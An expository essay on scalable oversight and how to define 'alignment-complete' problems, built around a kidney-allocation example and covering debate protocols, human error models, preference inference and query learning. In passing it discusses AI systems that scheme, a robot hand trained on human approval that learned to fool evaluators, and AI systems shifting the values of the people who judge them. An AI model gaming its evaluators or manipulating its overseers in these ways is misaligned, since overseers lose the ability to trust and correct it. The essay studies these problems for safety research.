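For that claim to hold, M has to handle systematic error as well as noise. Repeating a question doesn't correct systematic error, so M has to reach its conclusion through different questions. Few procedures will be that well designed. Researchers will more likely have a procedure that would be safe if H made no errors, or only random ones, and will need to protect it from the errors it can't handle.

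Irving's suggestion is to assume that H isn't wrong too often, without assuming that anybody knows where the errors are. With μ as a probability distribution over questions, the assumption is

Pr(H is wrong on x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

In the debate that uses this assumption, the proponent is called Alice and the critic is called Bob. Bob gets an extra power.

1. Bob chooses a rule R that marks every possible question with a 0 or a 1.
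2. Whenever the debate puts a question marked 1 to H, Bob may replace H's answer with any other answer.
3. R may mark at most a fraction ε of questions, as measured by μ.

If Alice defends a false claim by relying on H's mistakes, Bob can mark the questions that H gets wrong and put in the right answers. The assumption guarantees that Bob is allowed enough changes to do this. But nothing forces him to make only honest changes, so Alice must be able to defend a true claim against any changes he is allowed to make. If both systems have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the claim would still hold after the loss of any ε-fraction of H's answers.

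Suppose a debate about a transplant plan can draw on 200 equally likely questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can overwrite two answers. If Alice's case is a single chain of reasoning, he can break it by overwriting one answer. But if she has three grounds that are each sufficient and share no questions, he can break only two of them, and she still wins. As in the other protocols, some true claims lose because their support is too fragile.

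Bob can't write R down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. To find out whether R marks a question, the protocol asks Cliff, then resets Cliff to the saved state so that earlier questions don't affect later answers. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff marks too many. But Cliff has to work out which answers to reject before the debate shows which ones matter. Irving thought it might be possible to build Cliff step by step during the debate, but didn't know how.

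### Which questions count

The assumption about ε means little until somebody chooses μ. One candidate is the natural distribution, made up of the questions people ordinarily face. Suppose surgeons ordinarily face a million different questions, all equally common, and our surgeon is wrong on 1 per cent of them, or 10,000. Debaters train to win, so they may learn to ask odd questions that nearly all fall among those 10,000. She would then be wrong almost every time debaters consulted her, even though she is right 99 per cent of the time in her ordinary work.

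The other candidate is the induced distribution, meaning the questions that trained debaters put to H. Researchers can observe it by watching the debates. But they then have to assume that H is nearly always right about questions that AI systems chose in order to win, and her record in the clinic is little evidence of that.

A reader asked Irving how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with H's. One reply was that researchers can sometimes get better answers by using larger teams, more expertise and more time. If they know μ, they can use those answers to estimate how often an ordinary H goes wrong. This works only to the extent that the better team avoids the errors it is meant to reveal. The other reply was to raise ε until the AI systems stop making progress on the task, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option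 "isn't amazing". It finds the most error the developers can guard against while the systems still make progress, which may be less than the amount H makes.

The same reader offered an analogy in which the human is replaced by a halting oracle, a device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. The debate is about whether a particular program T stops, and μ is spread evenly over all programs. If Bob chooses R after hearing the question, he can mark every program that bears on T. The rules allow this because those programs are a tiny fraction of the total, and Alice loses unless she can prove the answer without the oracle.

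The hospital could face the same problem. If a plan for its kidney service depends on 300 of the million questions, Bob can overwrite all 300 and still overwrite 9,700 others. If μ instead covers only the 300 questions relevant to this plan, Bob can overwrite just three. But the hospital must then assume that the surgeon is right about 99 per cent of those 300, and it would need a similar assumption for every other debate.

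### Where human judgement fails in a pattern

Irving and other researchers have since argued that H's errors may be common where oversight matters most. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss plans to have AI systems do the research needed to align their successors. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard because people systematically misjudge the results.

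An important task of this second sort is deciding what a safety test shows. Researchers can't put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they test it in safer settings and judge how far the results apply elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as evidence that experts can share an error in such judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Polling more physicists in 1880 would not have corrected the error.

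Physics recovered because people kept testing their ideas. Alignment researchers may not have the same chance, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Training on human approval also changes which errors remain. Suppose an AI system's reports contain 100 arithmetic errors, of which reviewers catch 90 per cent, and 100 misread experiments, of which they catch 10 per cent. Reviewers catch half of all errors. If training removes everything they catch, 10 arithmetic errors and 90 misread experiments remain, and reviewers with the same skills would catch only 18 per cent of them. An estimate of H's error rate made before training would therefore be far too low afterwards.

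Dividing the work into smaller questions still leaves some that require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment is to whether the next AI system is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing protocols assume that a person can answer each small question clearly and correctly, but experts may well disagree. Division still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though they consider how often this is true in alignment research an open question.

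The answers may also be wrong together, like articles that all rely on the same flawed trial. If ten papers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of error, all ten will be wrong about once in ten million times, but if they all depend on one assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, all ten will be wrong 20 per cent of the time. Alice's three grounds could fail together in the same way, since they may share an assumption even when they have no question in common.

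Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on tasks that an expert can mark but a non-expert can't, or on finished research projects whose results the AI system has never seen. Both supply the answer key that Irving's reader asked for, because whether an AI system is scheming or an experiment worked is a matter of fact. However, finished projects don't contain the correct value of w.

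### The same answers from opposite values

Perhaps a machine could discover H's errors by studying her answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that her behaviour alone can never be enough. They describe a person by two components. The reward function R records how much she values each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour, and includes all her biases and limitations. Together they produce her policy π, a complete account of what she does in every situation:

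p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine knows π perfectly, which in terms of the query definition means it already has H(x) for every x. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies the equation. One such p is the planner that produces π no matter what R is.

Suppose the surgeon answers A when the page lists years of life first, and B when it lists years of waiting first. At least five explanations are consistent with both answers.

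| What she values | How she turns it into an answer |
|---|---|
| A getting the kidney | Chooses well when years of life come first; the other layout misleads her |
| B getting the kidney | Chooses well when years of waiting come first; the other layout misleads her |
| A under one layout, B under the other | Always chooses what she values |
| B under the layout where she names A, and A under the other | Always chooses the opposite of what she values |
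| Neither patient over the other | Gives these answers out of habit |

We can't tell which of these accounts is right by observing more of her responses to the two pages, because they all predict the same responses. The choice matters a great deal because, by a related theorem, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

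Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and find that this rule doesn't identify her values. The account "She always chooses what she values" needs only a table of her answers and one short instruction. A realistic account also has to specify the strength of each bias in each situation. For instance, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so an account in which she wants the exact opposite is about as simple as the true one. These results require a reasonable choice of programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments,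 not a proof, for their conjecture that the realistic account is more complicated.

One side of the original dilemma treats H's answers as settling what is right. This means adopting the third row of the table, on which she values whatever she chooses and never errs. H's answers support this row no more than they support the other four, although it may look neutral because it adds nothing to her answers.

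To choose a row, the machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which no observation can supply. They compare this with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. People make such assumptions about one another every day, and they must share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Most would agree that the order of lines on a page is no reason to prefer a patient, which rules out the third and fourth rows. But the first two rows remain, and her values in one are the opposite of her values in the other.

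The hospital could ask the surgeon which of her answers was the mistake. Her reply would be one more piece of behaviour, and the machine would have to assume that it deserves more trust than the others. That assumption is often sensible but not always safe. Slovic and Tversky found in a 1974 study, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite, that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

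### Modelling what the person believed

One useful normative assumption is that a person's mistakes come from false beliefs about what she is judging, not from her values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) builds a theory on this assumption. It starts from an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by evaluating videos of it. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding the ball. A machine that treats this approval as a response to what the hand actually did learns to put the hand in front of the ball, but if it also has information about what the evaluators believed, it can infer that they were approving of grasping.

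In the theory, each outcome has features, such as years of life gained, and the person attaches a fixed reward to each feature. The true value of an outcome is the sum

(how much of each feature is present) × (its reward).

Her score is the same sum, calculated from the features she believes are present rather than the ones that are. If the machine has access to both her beliefs and the true features, it can infer her rewards from her scores and then apply those rewards to the true features.

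A machine that has only the files infers from the tired surgeon's choice that 20 + w is greater than 10 + 6w, so it concludes that the weight w is below 2, when it is actually 3. If the machine also has the information that she read "six months", it infers only that 20 + w is greater than 10 + 0.5w, which is true for every positive w, so it learns nothing about the weight from this case. If it learns from her other decisions that w is 3, it can correct her and give the kidney to B.

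The oracle can miss some faults, but she must notice each type of fault in at least one case. In Lang and Forré's example, a person scores pieces of computer code, one of which contains a security flaw she doesn't notice. If she never notices such a flaw in anything she scores, her scores carry no information about how much she minds them, and a machine could even conclude that she likes them. Adding one piece of code in which she does notice a flaw solves the problem, even though she still misjudges the piece whose flaw she missed. In general, her scores determine the true values if the features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in the things she scored.

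The theory makes the demanding assumptions that values add up across features and that the machine knows what the person believes. Lang and Forré relax the second assumption by allowing any model of the person's beliefs that is flexible enough to represent the true one, provided her scores still leave no ambiguity about her values under it. They suggest taking the features from a large AI model's internal representations and estimating her beliefs by prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments on it.

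They also point out a trivial version of the theory, in which the only feature is "goodness". The machine would then have to know how much goodness each outcome contains, which is what it was trying to learn. This is the charge of circularity again, and it shows that the method can correct the surgeon only about things the hospital can find out without her, such as years of life and years of waiting. The theory defines the true value of an outcome by the rewards she attaches to its features, so the method can't correct her about w. In Wright's terms, her judgements track the features and determine the weights.

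### Which questions an answer can settle

That division suggests how to sort questions. A person's answer can settle whether she consents to an operation, which of two holidays she wants, or which of two equally defensible options she will commit to. Copying H is appropriate for these questions as long as she is awake, informed and free from pressure. Designers can check those conditions without first deciding what she ought to say. A manipulated answer doesn't meet them, so it isn't right merely because she gave it.

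The oracle's answer doesn't determine how long a patient will live, whether a program has a security flaw or whether an AI system is scheming. For these questions, the definition of alignment should refer to the fact itself and treat H as evidence about it. An error rate such as ε then makes sense, even when it is hard to measure.

Jackman's account of error fits best when the oracle applies a rule to a new case, such as whether B "chose" to delay his transplant. It fits because a conflict with other decisions could reveal a mistake, while no measurement of B would.

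Whether the oracle can be wrong about the weight w depends on whether the question is what the hospital's rule is or what weight is fair. If a committee has the authority to set the rule, its vote for 2.5 makes 2.5 the rule. The vote doesn't make 2.5 fair, and the committee may later decide that it wasn't. A machine meant to follow hospital policy can therefore take the vote as final, but a machine meant to allocate kidneys fairly can't. When the surgeon answers "A", her answer combines a reading of the files, a forecast, an interpretation of the rule and a weight, and a machine that receives only the letter can't identify which of these to correct.

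## How many answers would be enough

Suppose the surgeon had none of these faults. She reads every file correctly, her answer never changes with the wording or the hour, and everyone accepts that her answer is right. H is then a fixed function, and the machine can query it for any situation. But the hospital can't ask her about every patient it will treat. It can collect only a finite list of answers, and its system has to act in situations that aren't on the list.

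### Questions about cases and questions about rules

In Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, a learner has to identify an unknown set by questioning an oracle. One example is poker. The unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second, and the learner can recognize the cards but doesn't know the rules of the game. Two kinds of question matter most here:

- A membership query names one item and asks whether it belongs to the set. If the learner asks whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, the oracle answers no.
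- An equivalence query proposes a whole rule and asks whether it is exactly right. If it isn't, the oracle returns a counterexample. The learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The oracle could then point to the pair of twos, which loses to the jacks.

In the query definition, H answers only membership queries, because H(x) is what to do in one situation. To answer an equivalence query, the surgeon would have to examine the system's entire policy and find any situation where it departs from her judgement, and if she could do that reliably, she would have little need for scalable oversight.

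Angluin also doubts that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, and offers a substitute. Draw cases at random, and compare the expert's answer with the proposed rule on each. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample, and if there is none after enough cases, the learner accepts the rule. The i-th such test needs

(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

cases, where ε is the error rate the hospital will tolerate and δ is the chance it will take of accepting a worse rule. With ε at 1 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, the first test takes 369 cases and the second 439. Random cases rarely include rare ones, though, so a rule that fails for one patient in a million would almost certainly pass.

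### Twenty facts about a patient

Suppose the hospital records 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient and wants to learn which patients the surgeon would approve for a transplant. Twenty facts can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. The number of membership queries the machine needs in the worst case depends on what the hospital assumes about the surgeon's rule.

| Assumption about her rule | Possible rules | Answers needed |
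|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to the power 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| It approves exactly one combination of facts | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
| It approves everyone who has all the facts on some checklist | 1,048,576 | 20 |

With no assumption, each answer settles one combination and leaves the others open. After 1,048,575 answers, two rules are still possible, differing only on the last combination. At half a minute per answer, the surgeon would need more than 8,700 hours to answer for every combination. Equivalence queries don't help in general either. One of Angluin's strategies always proposes, for each combination, the answer that most of the remaining rules give, so each counterexample eliminates at least half of them. For N rules, that strategy needs at most log₂ N queries, which is again 1,048,576 here.

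Learning the checklist takes ten minutes. The machine describes a patient for whom every fact except the first is true, and asks whether the surgeon would approve. If she says no, the first fact is on her checklist, and if she says yes, it isn't. The machine does the same for the other 19 facts and can then decide the remaining 1,048,556 combinations without her.

The second and third rows of the table have the same number of possible rules, so a short list of candidates isn't enough to keep the number of answers low. That number also depends on how the possible rules relate to one another. If the surgeon approves only one combination, each "no" eliminates one candidate, whereas if she uses a checklist, each answer eliminates half of those that remain.

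The surgeon never said that she uses a checklist. Her 20 answers are consistent with 2 to the power 1,048,556 different rules, only one of which is a checklist. Suppose two of the facts are that the patient has a carer at home and that the patient has a telephone. She will approve someone who lacks one of these, but not someone who lacks both, because nobody could then call for help. Each of the 20 questions describes a patient who lacks only one fact, so the machine never asks about a patient who lacks both. It concludes that neither fact matters and approves patients she would refuse, even though she answered every question truthfully.

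If the hospital asked more questions, it could make the weaker assumption that the surgeon approves any patient who meets at least one of several checklists. Two checklists, one with the carer and one with the telephone, would cover the case the machine missed. Angluin's method starts with a patient whom the surgeon approves but the current rule rejects. It removes facts one at a time, putting a fact back if she would no longer approve. The facts that remain form a new checklist. For five checklists and 20 facts, this takes at most 100 membership queries and six equivalence queries. Random tests can replace the equivalence queries, but this takes about 3,250 more answers if the hospital accepts an error rate of 1 per cent. The method still assumes that no fact counts against a patient.

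The machine can't ask H whether the assumption is true, because she only answers questions about one situation at a time, and "Do you use a checklist?" is about a million. Random tests are more useful because they work whatever form her rule takes. If the system agrees with her on 300 random files, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that it errs on fewer than about 1 per cent of such patients. This replaces the assumption about her values with an assumption that future patients will resemble the ones in the files.

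*Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys later results that make this dependence on assumptions more exact. They tie the number of queries to various "dimensions", each a measure of the class of rules the learner considers. The hospital's formula for choosing between two patients gives a very small class, because the hospital has already fixed everything except one number, w. If w lies between 0 and 10, ten well-chosen comparisons will find it to within a hundredth.

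### The blur between a 5 and a 7

The count also relies on the surgeon being able to answer any question a machine makes up. In *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991), Baum likewise expected queries to be available for most problems of interest, for instance "by appeal to a human expert".

In 1992 Baum and Lang tried the algorithm on handwritten digits, with people as the oracle. A typical query showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997, *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*). Many of the images contained no recognizable symbol (Settles, 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*).

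The algorithm's blurs are unsurprising, because a learner can find a boundary quickly by querying points between a known 5 and a known 7, just as the machine in the threshold example queried the middle sample. The most informative questions are therefore often hard for people to answer. The checklist method has a related weakness, since a patient with 19 of the 20 facts may be impossible, such as a retired eight-year-old.

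One response was pool-based learning, in which the machine collects real, unlabelled examples and requests labels only for those it classifies with the least confidence. Settles describes a test in which a program learned to tell baseball messages from hockey messages. After 30 labels it was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent when it chose the 30 messages at random. Using real examples keeps the questions sensible, but the pool can't include situations that haven't happened yet.

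Angluin and colleagues instead let the person say "I don't know". Their algorithms can cope with a limited number of such replies, and in one version the final rule counts as correct however it treats those cases. That is reasonable for a blurred digit, because nobody needs to know which digit it is, but a patient still needs a decision when the surgeon is unsure.

Made-up questions can work when they mean something to the person answering. *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis* had a human annotator judge whether machine-written sentences were positive or negative, and found that this could save annotation time compared with other ways of choosing questions. Settles also describes a robot that designed its own experiments on yeast, which either grows in a new mixture or doesn't, however strange the mixture is. The robot cut costs a hundredfold compared with choosing experiments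 at random.

### What it costs to check a known rule

The debate protocol could settle a dispute about 10,000 files with one answer from the surgeon, rather than a million, because both debaters could already predict her answers. Their debate checks what follows from those answers.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of checking by its debate query complexity. For a function f, this is the smallest number of bits that a verifier must read, from the input x and the debate transcript, to decide f(x) correctly as long as one debater is honest. The transcript may be very long, because only the bits the verifier reads count and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

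Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes f, and the transcript lists the output of every gate. The verifier reads log₂ s bits for the critic's pointer to a faulty gate, and three more for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 for a circuit with a billion gates.

The main theorem states that a function's debate query complexity grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length exactly when the function is in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with the help of a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that around 20 bits must be queried, though the theorem allows a larger constant for harder functions. No debate can do much better, since a function that depends on all n bits of its input requires at least log₂ n queries.

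All of this assumes that f is fixed and that the verifier and both debaters know it. For the transplant decision, any known rule has a debate query complexity of at most 20, because the verifier can read all 20 facts and look up the answer. This is true even if the rule is so irregular that learning it would take 1,048,576 answers, because debate query complexity counts only the bits the verifier reads to apply the surgeon's rule to one patient, not the answers needed to learn the rule.

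The bits that the verifier reads also differ from human judgements, because checking a logic gate doesn't require answering a moral question such as who deserves a kidney. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count would change if the debate included questions about human values.

### Learning from an unknown judge

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think research on scalable oversight has concentrated on checking that a system computes f and has largely ignored how the system learns f. They want to focus on learning. They think an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in raw computing power than in what it has learned about the world.

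In their model, the debaters know only that their judge belongs to a class V of possible judges. Each round presents a new situation. One debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the right answer, and the verdict is an imperfect guide to it, because the side that is right can lose by arguing badly. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong answers the debaters propose.

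If the debaters cooperate and don't choose at random, the lowest limit on their mistakes that they can guarantee is the debate learning dimension of V. This is the most mistakes that any sequence of situations and verdicts can force on them, provided some judge in V could have given all those verdicts. If V contains every possible judge, the debaters may be wrong about each of the 1,048,576 combinations of facts the first time they meet it. To guarantee fewer mistakes, they need a smaller V, which requires an assumption about the surgeon before the first debate.

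The model also shows how a contest between debaters can hinder learning. In one example, the debate is over a single question, whose answer is 0 or 1, and the proposer can make one of two arguments. After the good argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever the opponent replies, but after the bad one, the judge repeats the opponent's reply. If the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, and the opponent agrees, the judge confirms the mistake, and the proposer has no reason to change.

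An opponent that minimizes its worst-case losses may well agree with the proposer. A proposer who knows the good argument can beat it every time, so all the opponent's strategies are equally good in the worst case. The debaters can then be wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average. Lechner and colleagues instead penalize the opponent only for losses it could have avoided. This gives it a reason to contradict the proposer, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5, however long the debate runs. This change isn't enough in another example, where opposed debaters can be wrong half the time while cooperating ones make at most one mistake.

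The cooperative model, however, assumes that both systems want to find the right answer, and engineers can't take that for granted if they are using debate to make the systems trustworthy. Learning this way is also sensitive to the judge's errors, since for some classes k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times the debate learning dimension.

### Whether models can already predict the answers

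One reply is that modern systems don't start with a million equally likely possibilities. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may predict most of the surgeon's answers before anyone asks her. The training data would then supply the assumptions that the oracle doesn't, and a few questions might settle the rest.

Good evidence supports part of this. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated with the real results at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' did, and stayed accurate for unpublished studies. According to *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models also agree more closely with people on the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

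Further training also improves predictions for new studies. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). For studies the models had never seen, the best model's predictions were 36 per cent closer to the distribution of people's responses.

Small changes to familiar questions can make a model much worse at predicting people's answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and on versions with a few words altered to change the meaning. Each model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at 0.64 or lower on the altered ones. For example, on a scale from −4 to 4, people gave a campaign to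 free wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.6 and a campaign to free rightfully convicted ones −1.35. GPT-4o-mini gave them 3.86 and 3.81.

All four models are now old, and newer ones may well detect such a change, but the experiment illustrates a general difficulty with relying on training data. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 was 0.98 on the original scenarios but only 0.71 on the altered ones. Their agreement on familiar cases did not determine how either would respond to unfamiliar ones, just as the surgeon's 20 answers did not determine her whole rule.

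Newer evidence is mixed. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, got better at predicting people with each generation. The later training that turns them into useful assistants made them worse at it, and the gap has grown. But Centaur, a model trained on data from earlier experiments, improved on new kinds of task, so further training doesn't always make models worse at predicting people.

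Binz and colleagues also gave the models personal details such as a participant's age, education and questionnaire results, but these made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person. Most of the successes are in predicting averages over many people. A hospital that has chosen one surgeon as H needs to predict her answers, including where they differ from other surgeons' answers.

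In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when circumstances change. They gave models short profiles of people, based on how those people had behaved in earlier economic games. The profiles improved predictions for new participants under new rules when the type of game stayed the same. When they used profiles from one type of game to predict behavior in another, such as using contributions to a shared fund to predict bargaining, the gains were uneven, and some predictions were worse than with no profile.

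The reply is therefore strongest for ordinary decisions, where a model may predict enough of the surgeon's answers that she has to settle only a few cases herself. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) recommends checking simulated answers against human data for each model and each hypothesis. The hospital can do this with the surgeon's past decisions, but if she has never made a particular kind of decision, the hospital must ask her before it can check the predictions.

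## What a sound definition of alignment-completeness would require

A theorist could formally define "alignment-complete" by adding a requirement for each way the naive query definition fails. The resulting definition is only an illustration, since a different choice at almost any step would produce a different class of problems.

### What the standard has to contain

The naive definition requires M(x) = H(x), so a system that invites Cat and Eve to dinner is misaligned if the host would have invited Ann and Cat, even though both pairs are peaceful and she would have been happy with either. The remedy is to give each question a set of acceptable answers and let the system return any of them. If the surgeon thinks neither patient has the stronger claim to the kidney, the set contains both names. Consulting H then takes more queries, because when the surgeon gives one name, the hospital must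 also ask whether she would have accepted the other.

She has no settled answer to some questions. Complexity theorists handle partial questions with promise problems. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, by Even, Selman and Yacobi, used them to study how hard it is to break codes. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 17*, defines a promise problem as a set of "yes" inputs and a set of "no" inputs that don't overlap. A solver must be right about both sets and may do anything with the remaining inputs.

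The promise for alignment could be that the surgeon names the same patient at least 95 per cent of the time, regardless of the page layout or the questions that came before. Keswani and colleagues designed their repeated pairs to range in difficulty, from pairs where seven of the eight features favoured one patient to pairs where four favoured each. People answered the easiest pairs more consistently, so this promise would keep more of those and exclude more of the others.

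A solver doesn't have to recognize whether an input satisfies the promise, and Bun notes that promise problems are most interesting when this is hard to determine. But a hospital would not want its system to give arbitrary answers for patients outside the promise set, so it could require the system to refer those cases to a person. The system would then have to learn which cases the surgeon wavers on, as well as what she thinks.

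A limit on queries rules out the system that forwards every case to H, but only if the limit covers all the cases together. Like earlier work on debate, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) aims for few queries on each problem. That isn't enough for alignment, because a system that asks one question per case still leaves every decision to the surgeon. With a limit on the total, she might give 500 answers, which take her 50 hours at six minutes each, after which the system decides 20,000 cases without her.

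The definition also needs an error model, so that a system isn't required to copy the surgeon's mistake when she misreads a file at the end of a long shift. The simplest one assumes, as Irving does, that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from a stated distribution μ. Her answers are then evidence about which answers are acceptable, but they don't define acceptability.

Finally, a system must not be able to score well by changing H. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) calls it "performative target shift" when an AI system influences the values that people later use to judge it. Großmann recommends fixing the target in advance, just as negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time, not by how it turned out. If the hospital fixes its standard on 1 January, a system gains nothing under that standard by persuading the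 surgeon in the spring. But the standard can go out of date, so people need to renew it through a process the system doesn't run.

A dated standard removes the reward for influence but doesn't prevent influence. The hospital could measure it by randomly assigning half its surgeons to work with the system for six months and the other half to work without it, then giving both groups the same 50 pairs of files to judge. A large difference between the groups' answers would be evidence that the system had changed the surgeons' judgements. The definition can set a limit, η, on this effect. A limit of zero would be too strict, since even a neutral interviewer's questions can affect later answers.

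### Whose answers count

The definition must also specify which people the standard comes from. Yampolskiy describes his HumanBest oracle as a "union of minds". This works for a mathematical proof, because if one person in the world can find it, HumanBest can return it and other people can check it. But suppose the surgeon would give the kidney to A and a patients' representative would give it to B. Both ways of deciding belong to the union, so if HumanBest returns everything that some human would say, it returns both names. If it returns only the best answer, somebody has to supply the standard for choosing the best answer, which the oracle was supposed to provide.

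HumanAverage avoids this when there are two patients, because the hospital can follow the majority. With three, a majority may not settle the question. Suppose a third patient, C, would gain eight years from the kidney, has waited four years and has three young children, while A has one child and B has none. Three people vote, and each cares most about a different fact.

| Voter | What she ranks by | First | Second | Third |
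|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Years gained (A 20, B 10, C 8) | A | B | C |
| Patients' representative | Years waited (B 6, C 4, A 1) | B | C | A |
| Social worker | Young children (C 3, A 1, B 0) | C | A | B |

The surgeon and the social worker prefer A to B. The surgeon and the representative prefer B to C. The representative and the social worker prefer C to A. Every patient therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each voter has a consistent ranking. This means that whoever sets the order of the comparisons can decide which patient gets the kidney. If the committee first compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, C gets it. If it starts with B and C, A gets it, and if it starts with A and C, B gets it.

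Giving points for each place in a ranking wouldn't help, because all three patients would tie. A cycle couldn't arise if the voters all used the hospital's formula and disagreed only about w, the weight for each year of waiting. For any two patients, voters with w above some value prefer one and voters below it prefer the other, so the majority always sides with the voter whose w is in the middle. The rankings that List and colleagues observed, in which people place the options along a shared line, also prevent cycles when the number of voters is odd. Deliberation can therefore make majority voting work better without making people agree.

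Alternatively, the definition could allow a set of acceptable answers, and the committee could declare all three patients acceptable. But the machine would then choose among them by a method that nobody had approved. Großmann cites an argument by Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik that combining people's preferences can merely move the value judgements elsewhere. That happens here, since the definition can require the hospital to state its rule for combining votes but can't supply the rule.

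### The definition in symbols

Let ℋ be a family of possible standards. Each H in ℋ specifies whose answers count, on what date, and how to combine them. S(H) is the set of questions on which H is stable, and H(u) is the set of acceptable answers to a question u in S(H). A problem P assigns a promise set D(P, H) to each H, and a nonempty set P(x, H) of acceptable answers to each x in D(P, H).

1. P belongs to the class C if some polynomial-time procedure M satisfies Mᴴ(x) ∈ P(x, H) for every H in ℋ and every x in D(P, H). The superscript means that M may consult H, but only about questions in S(H).
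2. N solves P for H if N(x) ∈ P(x, H) for every x in D(P, H).
3. P reduces to R if some polynomial-time procedure T, which never consults H, satisfies Tᴺ(x) ∈ P(x, H) for every H in ℋ, every x in D(P, H) and every N that solves R for H. Here T may consult N.
4. R is alignment-complete if R belongs to C and every problem in C reduces to R.
5. N learns R from H with Q answers if, after hearing at most Q answers, it gives an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − δ to a question drawn from μ on D(R, H). H may be wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and N may change the probability of any of H's answers by at most η.

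M may consult H because M only shows that H's judgements determine the right answers. T may not consult H, because allowing reductions to do so made even-number testing alignment-complete. N may ask H a limited number of questions and must then work without H.

T can still solve any problem that takes polynomial time and no human judgement, so all such problems count as equally easy. That would be a defect in a theory of computing time, but this definition is meant to measure how much a problem depends on H.

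### Two reductions for the kidney

Suppose the hospital has a system that chooses well between any two patients and wants to choose one from a list of 100. The reduction gives the system the first two files, then the winner's file and the third patient's, and so on to the end of the list. This takes 99 calls to the system and none to the surgeon. It works whether the surgeon cares most about years gained or years waited, or even if she favours the rich, because nothing in the reduction depends on what she values.

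The reduction needs a promise that the surgeon's acceptable choices fit a ranking, with ties allowed. Suppose the list contains A, B and C, where C is exactly like A but would gain one more month. The surgeon considers B's claim neither stronger nor weaker than A's or C's, so either choice is acceptable in any pair that includes B. The system may choose B over C, then A over B. A then wins the knockout, although C has a plainly stronger claim. The knockout also fails on the voting cycle.

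The system also has to be reliable on the pairs that the knockout produces. If it errs on one typical pair in a thousand, a knockout made up of 99 typical pairs would produce a wrong winner at most 9.9 per cent of the time. But later rounds tend to pair strong candidates with similar claims, and people's judgments are least stable when candidates are closely matched. A system that learned from typical pairs may do much worse on these.

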